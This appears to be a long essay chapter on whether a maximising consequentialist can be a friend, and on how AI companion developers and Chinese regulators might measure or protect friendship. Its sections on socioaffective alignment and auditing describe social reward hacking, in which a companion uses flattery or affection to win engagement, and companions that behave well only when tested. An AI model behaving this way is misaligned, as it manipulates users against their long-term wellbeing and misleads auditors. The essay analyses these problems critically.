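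## The hospital visit and the friend who maximises

A trial that surveyed both people in every pair could show how each felt and how often they met, but not why they kept meeting. Since the 1970s, moral philosophers have argued about whether someone who does everything a friend would do, but only to bring about as much good as possible, can be anybody's friend.

### Smith's visit

Michael Stocker (1976), in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, describes a patient who is recovering from a long illness and is bored and restless when Smith comes to see him again. The patient decides that Smith is a real friend and thanks him warmly for travelling across town. Smith protests that he always tries to do his duty, or whatever he thinks will be best. The patient takes this for modesty, but as they talk he realises that Smith means it literally. Smith came because he thought it was right,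 or because he knew nobody who needed cheering up more or would be easier to cheer up, rather than for the patient's sake.

Unlike the businessman's family, Smith has deceived nobody, and he has given up his afternoon. Stocker still thinks the visit lacks something of value. He accepts that motives often make little difference, since people can feed the sick just as well whatever their reasons. Love and friendship are exceptions because they consist partly in caring about someone for their own sake.

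Stocker begins his argument with an egoist who cares only about his own pleasure. Love and friendship are among the greatest pleasures, so the egoist has good reason to want them. He can arrange dinners and absorbing conversations. But loving someone means making that person's good a final aim. The egoist's only final aim is his own pleasure, so anyone who pleased him as much would do just as well.

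Someone who aims at the good of everyone has a similar problem:

1. Friendship partly consists in acting for the friend's own sake.
2. A person whose only final aim is to raise a total acts for the sake of the total.
3. To that person, a friend matters only as one way of raising it, and anyone who raised it equally would serve as well.
4. Such a person therefore lacks friendship, however kindly they behave.

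Stocker considers whether a richer theory of value would help. The philosopher G. E. Moore told people to maximise the good and counted loving relationships among good things. But someone who keeps up a relationship for the sake of the good in general could just as well take up skiing or write poetry. Stocker thinks that even someone who aims at the good of love in particular is not concerned with the beloved as a person, because anyone who offered the same amount of that good would do.

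Trying to maximise the number of friendships doesn't help either. Suppose Smith wants the world to contain as many friendships as possible, and visits the patient to keep one of them going. He would skip the visit if he could spend the afternoon introducing lonely strangers to each other, and this would create two new friendships and end only his own. He would also be wrong to count himself and the patient as friends if he visits only to keep the total up.

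Stocker calls this split between a person's motives and their moral reasons "schizophrenia", a loose use of the word unrelated to the illness. He thinks that under modern moral theories, people must either live with the split or live without love or friendship.

### Acting from affection, on a condition

*Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (Railton, 1984) defends consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, but it begins with a husband who resembles Smith. When a friend praises John's devotion to his wife, Anne, John explains that people should help each other when they are especially well placed to do so, and that he knows Anne's needs best. Railton thinks Anne could reasonably be hurt, because she might have hoped that "It's Anne" would be reason enough.

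Helen, another of his characters, supports her friend Lisa through a depression and explains that friends owe each other such support. Lisa may find the answer chilling too, so the problem also affects people who think in terms of duties.

Railton contrasts John with Juan, who says of caring for his wife, Linda, that "it's almost a part of me to do it". Juan offers a general defence only when a friend presses him about the needier people he could be helping. He replies that the world is better when people can have relationships like his, and that those who try to save the world alone tend to burn out.

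Juan's reply depends on a distinction between what makes an act right and how a person should decide what to do. A consequentialist can judge acts by their results without calculating the results of every act. If calculating makes people worse husbands and friends, they have a consequentialist reason not to calculate. Railton calls someone who accepts this a sophisticated consequentialist.

Railton compares such a person to a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game. A coach tells him to concentrate on the game itself, and he comes to love it for its own sake. He would have given up the new approach if it had made him play worse, but his love of the game is still real. Similarly, Juan acts out of love for Linda, but he would try to change his life if he stopped thinking it was morally defensible. Railton calls this a counterfactual condition because it concerns what Juan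 would do in circumstances that may never arise.

Railton rejects the objection that a conditional commitment can't be a commitment to Linda herself, replying that "strength is not the same as structure". A man can love both his wife and his child for their own sakes, even though he couldn't put both first if their needs conflicted. Caring about someone for their own sake means having reasons to act that don't depend on a further purpose, but those reasons need not outweigh all others.

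Railton also allows that Juan may knowingly do less good than he could. Juan and Linda live apart during the week and normally meet every fortnight. When she seems low, he makes an extra trip, although the fare would have paid for Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Suppose the well would have done more good, even counting Linda's unhappiness if he stayed away. By Railton's standard, Juan does the wrong thing, but he may still have the right character. A less devoted Juan might become cynical and do less good over his lifetime.

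### Kapur, Cocking and Oakley

In *Why It Is Wrong to Be Always Guided by the Best*, Neera Badhwar Kapur (1991) accepts for the sake of argument that someone could live as Juan does without psychological strain, but argues that his two commitments are still logically inconsistent.

Kapur's argument concerns what she calls end friendship, which is close to Aristotle's friendship of character. Such a friend is irreplaceable, because nobody else has the same character and way of seeing things. Kapur imagines a society divided between two hostile religious camps, where a friendship across the divide is provoking violence. Ending the friendship might produce the best results, even counting the harm of giving in to prejudice. A consequentialist in that friendship would then have to conclude that she had no moral reason to hesitate, and that her loss was only personal.

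Kapur continues that an honest consequentialist friend has to combine two thoughts. As a friend, she values the other person out of friendship and can say "I place a special value on you". As a consequentialist, she has to add that she does so only as long as this promotes the overall good. Kapur concludes that such a person values her friend as a means. Judging dispositions or rules by their results, instead of single acts, doesn't avoid the problem, because the same condition applies to the disposition to be a friend.

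This conclusion goes further than her argument supports. As Railton's tennis player shows, a condition on a commitment need not be its purpose. A woman may love her brother only so long as he doesn't become a torturer, but that doesn't mean she loves him in order to prevent torture.

Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, raise an objection that doesn't depend on this step. They argue that looking only at Juan's motives misses the source of the problem, because relationships also differ in the conditions that govern them. For example, a physiotherapist may be sincerely fond of a patient and think only of him during sessions. If she would stop seeing him once treatment ended, the relationship is professional, whatever her feelings. They think that, similarly, a relationship governed by a commitment to the best overall results is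 not a friendship, even if the person always acts from affection in it.

*Intimate Relations* holds that friends must respond directly to reasons of love, and that people who become friends open themselves to having such reasons. On this view, Juan should be able to treat Linda's unhappiness as a reason to visit without having to justify it by appeal to the general good.

### How far Railton's defenders can answer

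Railton's defenders can reply that the condition applies to a whole way of living, and that the critics are wrong to apply it to each friendship. Someone who was ready to drop a friend whenever a better use of the time appeared would be a bad friend, and consequentialists can see this too. If real friendships are worth having, consequentialists should become people who keep their friends even when a particular friendship is not for the best, and who would reconsider only if living this way did more harm than good. The reply fits Juan's extra trip to see Linda, which he makes although he knows that the money could do more good elsewhere.

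Kapur would answer that the condition is still there, only less direct. But ordinary friendships also have limits. Kapur herself says that somebody might justifiably give up friendship for a life devoted to art or to relieving suffering, and that saving a friend wouldn't justify letting New York blow up. So a friendship can be real even if the friend would leave in some circumstances.

Kapur distinguishes between a friendship that other moral reasons outweigh and one whose moral worth depends entirely on its results. A soldier may rightly put his country before his friend and still have wronged the friend, or at least overridden a real claim the friend had. Kapur thinks consequentialism implies that the friend has no such claim left if honouring it would produce worse results.

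Railton has a partial answer to this too. He includes solidarity among the things that are good in themselves, and in a note he says that a particular friendship is itself valuable and not a means to some abstract good called friendship. The end of a friendship would therefore count as a real loss in his calculation, even when something outweighed it. But Juan's theory would give his own friendship no more weight than an equally good one between two strangers, and Kapur thinks that people are permitted to give their own friendships more weight.

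*The Alienation Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, offers a different defence of this form of consequentialism, which aims at everyone's welfare. On this defence, a utilitarian doesn't have to care about a total. She can care directly about each person, and her concern for the general good can include all these particular concerns. A better Smith would then say that he came because the patient was miserable and he minded. His answer would be much less cold, and he would be acting for the patient's sake. But he would mind equally about a stranger in the next bed, so he would still be a well-meaning visitor rather than the patient's friend.

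Other defenders reject the critics' case more completely. In *Friendship and consequentialism*, Conee (2001) argues that every argument for a conflict between consequentialism and friendship fails, and that the theory encourages its reasonable followers to be "tremendously good friends". In *Consequentialism, teleology, and the new friendship critique*, Card (2004) says the critics either misunderstand the theory or give friendship too much importance.

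Scott Woodcock, in *When Will Your Consequentialist Friend Abandon You for the Greater Good?*, observes that philosophers have argued at length about whether the standard reply works but have neglected the question in his title. The answer matters because a friend who would leave only to prevent a catastrophe has much the same limits as other decent people, while one who would leave as soon as another option became slightly better is unlikely to reassure a hospital patient.

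Railton's defenders can therefore meet Stocker's objection about motives, because Juan acts for Linda's sake. They can only partly meet the objection about conditions. They can make the condition remote, but it still concerns whether the relationship is for the best overall, which may have nothing to do with Linda or with how she and Juan have treated each other. Railton concedes that this involves "a degree of alienation from Linda". But he doubts that it takes much value from the marriage, and asks critics to show that such a condition would destroy it.

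### Why a friend refuses to name a price

Railton suggests that people could give several goods different weights and judge acts by the weighted sum. In a simple form:

total value = *w*₁ × happiness + *w*₂ × knowledge + *w*₃ × solidarity + …

If the weights are fixed numbers, a large enough gain in one good makes up for the loss of any other. A given friendship would then be worth exactly as much as some amount of happiness, or of the things money can buy to produce it.

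In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that friends can't think of friendship this way. In his view, people who would consider exchanging a friend for money are not capable of having friends. Refusing to compare the two is part of being a friend, much as refusing to take bribes is part of being an honest judge.

Raz calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. He offers a test. Suppose a woman can't rank a job abroad at £60,000 against staying near her oldest friends. If the two were equally good, an extra £500 would make the job the better option. If she still can't rank them after the rise, they were not equally good.

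This doesn't make friendship infinitely valuable. If it did, she would have to refuse any job that carried the slightest risk of losing a friend, however much good the job would do. Raz claims that friendship and money can't be measured on a common scale, not that friendship ranks highest on one. Someone who prefers wealth to friends may be unfit for friendship, but he hasn't necessarily misjudged the value of either.

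One objection is that people trade time with friends for pay every week. A nurse who takes an extra four-hour shift for £120 instead of seeing a friend seems to value the evening with that friend at £120 or less. If they usually spend fifty such evenings together a year, an economist might value the friendship at no more than £6,000 a year.

But the nurse has sold an evening's work, and the friendship continues. Her friend will probably understand that she has rent to pay. A stranger's offer of £120 to stay away from the friend that evening, or £6,000 to drop her for a year, would be quite different. Raz makes a similar point about marriage. Many people would be indignant if offered money to stay away from their spouse for a month, yet would take a well-paid job that kept them away just as long. They would lose the same amount of company either way, but they would be selling it only in the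 first case.

The objection still has some force, because the difference isn't always clear. Someone who takes every extra shift for years without needing the money has let the friendship lapse, even though she never agreed to give it up for money. Her choices together show something about how much she cared, although no single shift does.

The philosopher Ruth Chang has suggested another explanation for the indignation. People may be able to compare friendship with cash, and find friendship so much better that the offer is an insult. This explanation fits an offer of £50 well, but fits the woman with the job abroad less well, because she hesitates between two options that both matter to her.

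Railton could reply that his weights belong to the theory and that Juan never has to think about them. This wouldn't satisfy Raz, who holds that believing friendship has no price is part of being a friend, whether or not anyone ever makes an offer. If Raz is right, Juan can't fully accept the weighted sum and remain Linda's friend, however rarely he consults it.

### Kindness that depended on money

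Whether a person would sell a friendship or leave it for a better cause is a fact about what they would do in other circumstances. Philip Pettit builds a general theory on such facts in *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015). He argues that receiving favours from someone is not enough to make them a friend. The favours must be robust, meaning that they would have continued even if, for instance, helping had become less convenient or the friend less amusing.

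Pettit finds the same structure in other goods. In his earlier work on freedom, he discusses a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. Pettit denies that the slave is free, because he can do as he likes only while the master's good mood lasts. Similarly, someone can receive kindness every day and have no friend, if the kindness depends on the wrong things.

Suppose a rich man, Martin, has two companions, Clare and Peter. For a year they treat him exactly the same way. Each has dinner with him every week, remembers his birthday and sits with him after an operation. Martin keeps his money throughout. If he had lost it, Clare would have kept seeing him, but Peter would have gradually stopped.

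Peter may like Martin and sincerely believe that he would stand by him, though he has never had to find out. He could therefore answer a questionnaire honestly and still be wrong, and so could Martin. A record of everything the three of them did and felt that year might contain nothing to distinguish the two companions.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows why watching for longer would not help:

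new odds = old odds × (chance of this conduct from a friend like Clare ÷ chance of it from a friend like Peter)

While Martin stays rich, a Clare and a Peter would both certainly turn up to dinner, so the fraction is 1 and the odds never change. If he starts the year thinking a companion is equally likely to be either, he should still think so after 52 dinners. But suppose he then loses half his fortune, and that a Clare has a 90% chance of staying and a Peter only 20%. If the companion stays, the odds become 4.5 to 1 in favour of a Clare, a probability of about 82%.

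Smith, the hospital visitor, is a more complicated case because he visits whoever most needs cheering up, whether or not that person is rich. The table shows what each would do if Martin were the patient.

| Circumstance | Clare | Peter | Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year as it happened | Visits | Visits | Visits |
| Martin loses his money | Visits | Stops | Visits |
| A stranger needs cheering up more | Visits | Visits | Goes to the stranger |

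Smith's kindness is more robust than Peter's when it comes to money, but it fails when a needier stranger appears. A kinder rule, such as never deserting anyone he has begun to visit, would make him as dependable as Clare, but he still would not be a friend if he came only because of the rule. Pettit discusses friendship as an attachment, a tie to a particular person. Dependable favour is therefore necessary for friendship but not sufficient.

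Pettit doesn't require friends to stay whatever happens, either. If Martin began cheating pensioners out of their savings, Clare could leave without having been a false friend. Railton's dispute with his critics is partly about which circumstances a friendship must survive, and these are hard to specify exactly. Juan would stay with Linda through poverty and illness, but he would try to change his life if he came to think it indefensible. Whether that makes him a lesser friend depends on whether a friendship has to survive that discovery. The idea of robustness alone doesn't settle this, and Pettit, himself a consequentialist, doesn't offer it as a refutation of consequentialism.

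It may seem strange that something that never happened could affect what Martin has. A sceptic could say that if he died rich, he lost nothing through Peter's unreliability. One could also reply that Clare's affection is valuable in itself, and that what she would have done only shows how deep it is. On that view, Clare and Peter already differ in the year as it happened, in what each of them cares about. Either way, counting dinners and visits can't reveal the difference.

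### Being a friend and promoting friendship

Stocker's argument applies to the friends themselves. The warden of a university hall might also want to increase the number of friendships, and she could make that her only aim without conflicting with his argument. She could put a large kitchen on every floor and house new students in small groups. The students would then make friends for their own reasons, and her interest in the total would not affect how they treat one another. Li's team did something similar when they paired students in the University of British Columbia trial.

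A student who learned that the warden had planned the kitchens to encourage friendships would have no reason to doubt the friends he made there, but he would if he learned that she had paid his neighbour to befriend him. If the warden herself began having tea with lonely students to improve her figures, she would be in Smith's position.

Raz's refusal to put a price on friendship also applies differently to her. Suppose a kitchen costs £20,000 and leads to forty friendships that would not otherwise have formed. She can work out that creating good conditions for each friendship cost £500, and compare this with the benefits of a new library. The £500 doesn't measure what any of the students would accept to give up a friend.

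Kapur imagines an extreme case of promoting friendships from outside, a society in which most consequentialists have real friendships and a few Guardians are always ready to sacrifice their own for the greater good. The Guardians protect everyone else's chance to have friends but can have only instrumental friendships. Kapur objects that this gives them impoverished lives, and she sees no reason to accept a theory that needs such people when ordinary morality lets everyone have friends. The warden doesn't have this problem, because she can stop promoting friendships at the end of the day and spend time with her own friends.

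But the warden can still wrong her students. Suppose two of them are inseparable, and she expects that moving them to different buildings would end their friendship but lead each to make two new friends. With four friendships gained and one lost, her total would rise by three. She isn't their friend, so she wouldn't be betraying one, but the students could fairly complain that she had no right to trade their friendship for others.

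Philosophers explain such complaints in different ways. T. M. Scanlon argues that valuing friendship mainly involves being a good friend, and that nobody shows how much he values it by betraying one friend to gain several. Thomas Hurka, in *Value and Friendship* (2006), points out that people who think values should only be promoted can still accept separate moral rules against acts that would have the best results. They could then condemn the betrayal too, but not because of the value of friendship. Either view could support a rule against separating the two students, but the warden would need that rule in addition to her count.

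## Attempts to specify friendship in an objective or a rule

The warden of a university hall who wants her students to make friends needs some way to tell when two of them have done so. A company that wants its companion app to support its users' friendships has the same problem. It can put mutual regard into a mission statement, but to train a system or choose between two versions of one, it needs a number calculated from something it can record. Regulators have a similar problem, because an inspector must be able to check whether a company has obeyed a rule.

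### When the counterfeit leaves the same record

Suppose a company records everything that a user and a partner said and did together for a year, along with the user's answers to any questionnaires. A score is a rule that turns such a record into a number. The argument against relying on a score then runs as follows:

1. A score depends only on the record.
2. Some friendships have a counterfeit that leaves the same record.
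3. The score therefore rates the friendship and the counterfeit equally.
4. An optimiser, meaning any process that searches for a high score at a low cost, takes whichever of the two is cheaper to produce.
5. If the counterfeit is cheaper, the optimiser takes the counterfeit.

A more sophisticated score has the same problem. If both relationships leave the same record *r*, any score *S* gives both the value *S*(*r*), whether *S* is a count of messages or a reward model with billions of parameters. Martin's year with Clare and Peter shows how the second step can be true, since the two companions behaved identically as long as he stayed rich.

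The argument is compatible with defining friendship as a relationship in which each person cares about the other for the other's own sake, and each knows it. That definition is usable, and people apply it to their own lives, though they are sometimes wrong. But nobody can calculate whether a relationship meets the definition from a record that lacks the relevant facts.

Among people, counterfeit affection is often no easier to produce than the real thing. The deceived businessman's wife had to feign love for years, while a wife who loved him would have done the same things with much less effort. The assumption that the counterfeit is easier is more plausible for software. A chatbot can produce the words "I missed you" for a fraction of a penny, and developers have no recognised method for building one that misses anybody. Even on Weijers and Munn's less demanding account, the developer would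 have to train the chatbot to pursue the user's good, which is much harder to measure than whether the user writes again.

Collecting more evidence weakens the second step. If there were 1,000 possible counterfeits and each independent test exposed 80% of those that remained, three tests would leave 8, and five would probably leave none. But this assumes that nobody designed the counterfeits to pass the tests. A developer who trains a system to pass the first three tests is searching for the 8 counterfeits that survive them. Tests therefore work best when the developer can't predict them and doesn't use the results for training.

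Some signs also require a sacrifice that a pretender wouldn't make. Peter might happily eat fifty dinners a year with Martin for £2,000 worth of presents, but he would not lend a bankrupt Martin £20,000 that he never expected to get back. A sign separates friends from pretenders when the sacrifice is greater than the pretender's gain but still one a friend would willingly make. Such a sign doesn't rule out every other motive. Smith, for example, crossed town to the hospital out of duty.

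A friend who stays up all night talking with someone gives up a night's sleep, but a chatbot gives up nothing, so the same conversation is much weaker evidence of friendship when it comes from a chatbot. The company behind the chatbot can lose revenue, however, so if it helps a paying customer to leave, that is harder to dismiss as pretence than any number of affectionate messages.

### Three designs for a companion

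O'Driscoll and Dechant, in *Processed Empathy*, a position paper for a 2026 workshop, propose that developers judge companions by "real-world human engagement", the user's contact with other people, rather than by engagement with the companion. They also want features that discourage users from replacing that contact. Part of their reasoning is that only a living thing, which can suffer and die, can care. A developer who rejects that claim could still adopt the metric, because it doesn't depend on whether a companion can care.

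In an invented example, a company tests three designs for a companion, each on a similar group of users. Design A is warm and encourages long conversations. Design B ends conversations sooner and helps users arrange to see people. Design C is the same as B but also prompts users every evening to log any contact with another person, however trivial.

| Average per user | Design A | Design B | Design C |
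|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes a day with the companion | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Separation distress (0–100) | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| In-person hours a week, as logged | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| In-person hours a week, in fact | 8 | 11 | 11 |

If the company goes by minutes or by separation distress, it chooses A, and its users spend three hours a week less with other people than they would with B. If it goes by in-person hours, it chooses B over A, but once C is available it chooses C, because its figures show 13 hours for C and 11 for B. The two extra hours are not real, because C's users answer the prompt by logging a few seconds spent nodding to a neighbour or speaking to a barista as a quarter of an hour. No user of C sees friends more than a user of B does, and no friendship has improved.

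Combining the measures doesn't solve this. Suppose the company subtracts one point from the logged hours for every 20 minutes a day spent with the companion. A then scores 5, B 10 and C 12. The company has corrected its preference for A but still chooses C.

It could replace the log with a phone sensor that detects when other people are nearby. The prompt would then be useless, but a design that persuaded users to sit alone in busy cafés would score well. Even an accurate count of hours spent with other people would include hours spent arguing with a flatmate. In-person time is still a much better proxy than the first two, since friendships usually need some of it. Researchers also found it informative in the displacement trials, where nobody was trying to raise it.

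O'Driscoll and Dechant also caution that no evidence shows that social skills people practise with AI carry over to other settings. A company that expected B to work by rehearsing conversations with users would need to check that users went on to have those conversations with people.

### Asking the other person

The company could ask the people its users spend time with about those relationships. The barista would not name the user as a friend, so C's two extra hours would not count. A design that left users' friends feeling neglected would also score lower, even if the users were content.

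This remedy is hard to put into practice because those friends never signed up for the app, and users who confide in a companion may not want its maker contacting the people they confide about. Researchers could occasionally contact the friends of a sample of volunteers, with everyone's consent. That would be too slow to help choose between replies, but the slowness is partly an advantage, because a company can't easily optimise for a number it sees once a year. People can also keep up signs of friendship that involve both of them out of habit, as they do with Snapchat streaks.

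It would not help anyone decide whether the companion itself is a friend, because the other party is then the chatbot, and training can make a chatbot say more often that it cares about the user.

### Asking the user later

Knox and colleagues distinguish between serving a person's first-order agency, by giving them what they want now, and serving their second-order agency, by taking account of what they want to want. Giving a cigarette to a smoker who is trying to quit serves only the first. A company could try to serve the second by asking users a month later whether they would spend that time the same way again.

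That question would probably identify many people like those in Kirk's trial who wanted the model more while liking it less. But the company would also have to ask former users. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 users stay and 80% of them endorse their time with the app, while only 20% of the 400 who leave do. A survey of current users would show 80% approval, although the figure for all 1,000 users is 56%.

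Endorsement also depends on what people know. The businessman would have endorsed his marriage every year until he died. A company could reduce this problem by explaining how it selected the companion's replies and what it was trying to increase before it asks the question. In the Freiburg experiments, participants learned by email that nobody had been writing to them. Asking them to rate their closeness again after that email would have shown how much of that closeness depended on the false belief.

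If a user knows all this and still endorses the time they spent, that is a good reason to respect their choice. But they are judging whether the app was worth using, and people can sensibly approve of time spent with something that is not their friend.

### Testing the companion on a customer who is leaving

A friend should stay kind when what they stand to gain changes, which is roughly Pettit's account of robust favour. An outside auditor could test whether a companion does this by opening several hundred accounts with the same history. In half of them, the simulated user mentions having decided to cancel the subscription that evening. In the other half, the user mentions a plan to repaint the kitchen. Every user then asks for help with the same problem, such as writing an apology to a sister.

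Coders who don't know which users are leaving would rate each reply for warmth, helpfulness and pressure to stay. If the company's interests have shaped the companion's behaviour, replies to departing users might be colder and less careful, or suddenly affectionate. De Freitas and colleagues tested something similar with goodbyes, but a cancellation costs the company all of that user's future payments, far more than the few minutes of use it loses when someone logs off for the night.

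The weakness is that a developer could train the companion to behave well whenever a user mentions cancelling. It might still turn cold when the user runs out of free messages, or needy when the user finds a girlfriend. Auditors would need to vary the circumstances and keep some secret. A companion that passed every version of the test would be dependable in the way Smith might be, and users would benefit from that whether or not anyone called it friendship.

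### Limits in place of maximising

The company could also stop trying to make any of these numbers as large as possible. In the invented example, it might give credit for in-person time only up to 10 hours a week:

score = the smaller of (hours logged) and 10

A scores 8, while B and C both score 10. The prompt that inflated C's figure no longer lifts C above B, and because the prompt takes work to build, the company has a small reason to prefer B. A limit therefore reduces the reward for gaming the measure.

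It does not remove that reward. Adding the same prompt to A might raise its logged hours from 8 to 10, level with B. The company would then need a second limit, such as no more than 30 minutes a day with the companion, to exclude A again. Each limit is also a judgement that may be wrong for some users. Thirty minutes a day could be plenty for a student with a hundred neighbours but too little for a housebound widower.

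Companies sometimes choose a blunter limit. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would remove open-ended chat for users under 18, according to Mondaq's *当AI成为“陪伴者*, a legal guide to companion products. Removing the chat protects teenagers from one kind of companion without anyone having to measure their attachment, but it also takes the chat away from those it was helping.

### Socioaffective alignment

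All of these remedies assume the user has settled preferences that a company can consult. Hannah Rose Kirk, who later led the steering-vector trial, questioned this assumption with four colleagues in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025). Alignment usually means making an AI system act on the intentions or values of the people it serves. Kirk and her colleagues point out that, in a long relationship, the system also changes what its user wants and believes. An assistant can therefore satisfy a preference that it helped to create.

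They call one form of this social reward hacking. Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. In the social form, an AI uses relational cues, such as flattery or a show of affection, to get longer conversations and better ratings in ways that harm the user's long-term wellbeing. Design A might be an example.

Socioaffective alignment concerns how a system behaves within the relationship that it and its user form together. Kirk and her colleagues ask developers to consider three conflicts within the user:

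- The user's wellbeing now may conflict with their wellbeing later.
- The system may influence the user's choices so much that the user's autonomy suffers.
- The user may want an AI companion and also want to preserve relationships with people.

One proposal is to judge a system by how well it supports users' basic psychological needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness. This improves on asking users what they prefer in the moment, because they still need other people even when an AI companion makes them forget it. It also means the assessment considers from the start whether the companion is displacing human relationships.

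But relatedness is difficult to measure. If a developer used a questionnaire about feeling connected, design A could raise the score by making users feel connected to the companion. The developer would still have to decide whose companionship counts, and the idea of a basic need doesn't settle whether a chatbot's does. Socioaffective alignment helps developers ask better questions about what a relationship is doing to someone, but it doesn't supply a score they could safely maximise, and it includes no claim that an aligned companion would be a friend.

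### How developers measure emotional reliance

Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that OpenAI added "emotional reliance on AI" to its list of safety risks and trained ChatGPT's default GPT-5 model to discourage exclusive attachment. Clinicians helped the company define unhealthy attachment and how ChatGPT should respond to it.

Definitions of this kind let a developer estimate how many conversations show signs of unhealthy attachment and check how often the model's replies in those conversations follow the clinicians' guidance. The second measure is easier to improve because the developer controls the replies. But a model could follow the guidance perfectly, reminding a user every evening that friends matter too, while the user remained just as dependent on the model.

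Finding the affected users is difficult if they are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations show unhealthy attachment, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 900 conversations correctly and 9,990 incorrectly, so only about 8% of the flagged conversations would be real cases. The detector could still show whether the problem is growing, but a company that intervened after every flag would mostly reach people without an unhealthy attachment, such as someone who had a bad day.

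Goodhart's law also applies to numbers that companies want to lower. A developer can reduce measured reliance by making the model colder to everyone, by defining unhealthy attachment more narrowly, or by having the model respond in ways that teach users not to mention their feelings. Even so, treating reliance as a risk gives a company a reason to avoid design A, which it would have reason to choose if it counted reliance as a success. The word "exclusive" also matters because it refers to the user's other relationships, which most attachment scales leave out.

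### What China's measures forbid

Lawmakers can prohibit particular harms without defining friendship. China did this in its Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, which five government departments issued in April 2026 and which took effect on 15 July. The full text is available in Japanese in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's translation. These are the provisions that bear most closely on relationships:

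- Article 8 prohibits excessively catering to users, "inducing emotional dependency or addiction, and damaging users' real interpersonal relationships", in the English of Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). It separately prohibits using emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests.
- Article 10 prohibits providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence.
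- Article 14 prohibits offering virtual partners or virtual relatives to minors.
- Article 18 requires providers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, to remind them again if they show signs of excessive dependence, and to remind everyone of the time after each two hours of continuous use.
- Article 19 requires an easy way to leave, and forbids providers from obstructing a user who asks to stop by continuing the interaction.
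- Article 20 requires advance notice before a provider ends a service, or a prompt public notice if that is impossible.

The final text therefore bars providers from aiming to replace social interaction. Latham & Watkins describes this as a ban on designing services to do so, and Mondaq also refers to the provider's purpose. None of the measures' articles defines a good relationship. Providers may offer adults friendship, comfort or romance if they avoid the listed harms, and the measures encourage companionship for older people.

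Several of these rules cover conduct that researchers have documented. A companion that answers a goodbye by describing itself grabbing the user's arm would probably break Article 19. Luka's unannounced change to Replika in 2023 would be a harder case, because Article 20 covers ending a service and Luka removed only part of one.

Article 8 is ambiguous. It could prohibit catering too much, inducing dependence and damaging relationships as three separate things, or it could prohibit the first two only where they damage relationships. The Japanese translation fits the narrower reading better. On that reading, a regulator would have to show actual damage, which was difficult to establish even in trials with thousands of participants.

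*AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, attributes the provision to the worry that an endlessly patient and positive AI may change what people expect of each other and weaken their social skills. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) cites an experiment suggesting that an AI that sides with its users can affect their willingness to repair a relationship. A regulator could test for that effect more easily than for the loss of a friendship.

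### Which services the Chinese rules cover

The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) covered any product that simulated human traits and interacted with people emotionally. Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed that the draft's effect would depend on whether this meant only AI companions or virtually all chatbots. The final text is narrower, applying to continuing emotional interaction and exempting customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research that don't involve such interaction.

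This exemption makes sense if the danger comes from products that present themselves as friends. But displacement may not be limited to those products. Zhao and colleagues found that people saw others more after giving up AI assistants that most of them had used for work. 张 (2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼*, asks whether drawing the boundary by type of service is effective when general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT can also lead to emotional dependence. According to Mondaq, a product sold as a work assistant could still fall under the rules if it remembers an employee's moods across conversations, expresses feelings and maintains a relationship.

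董 and 汪 consider the term "emotional interaction" too vague to apply consistently. They propose asking whether the system keeps up an exchange with the same person over time, adapts to that person's history, goes beyond the task to offer comfort, and serves mainly to build a relationship. These questions would help an inspector identify a companion, but they describe what the product does, so they would apply equally to a companion that helped its users' friendships and one that harmed them.

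### How a provider could show compliance in China

Some of the duties are much easier to check than others.

| Duty | Possible evidence | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users they are talking to an AI | Screenshots from test accounts | Whether users still experience the relationship as mutual |
| Let users leave without obstruction | Replies to several thousand test goodbyes | Pressure that the coders don't recognise |
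| Not aim to replace social interaction | Training objectives, product tests and launch decisions | Effects that nobody at the company intended |
| Not damage real relationships | A randomised comparison with users of a different version, or with people not using the service | Effects that appear only after years |

Tests need many goodbyes because even a result with no failures leaves some doubt. As a rule of thumb, if *n* independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. Flourish produced no manipulative replies in 200 goodbyes, so its true rate could have been up to 1.5%. In an app with a million goodbyes a month, that would be 15,000 manipulative replies.

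The ban on aiming to replace social interaction depends on what counts as a goal. No provider is likely to write down that it wants to replace its users' friends. A company that chose design A because of its 60 minutes a day could truthfully say that it had never considered the users' friends. An inspector would learn more from the metric the company used to choose which design to launch. At Facebook, for example, the memo recording that Zuckerberg would not accept a material loss of MSI revealed more about the company's priorities than its public announcements did.

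Showing that a companion does not damage relationships requires an experiment. For an average difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, the number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting it, is roughly:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

For a difference of 0.1, this comes to about 1,570 people in each group. Article 22 already requires a safety assessment from services with 100,000 monthly users, and a service of that size could find enough participants. Ideally, an independent body would run the experiment and also survey some of the participants' friends.

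The measures do not explicitly require such an experiment. Article 23 lists what the safety assessment has to cover, including security, training data, crisis handling, complaints, and the number, age and usage time of users. Providers would therefore have to report usage time, which is an engagement metric, but not users' contact with friends or other people, though a final item allows for other matters that call for assessment.

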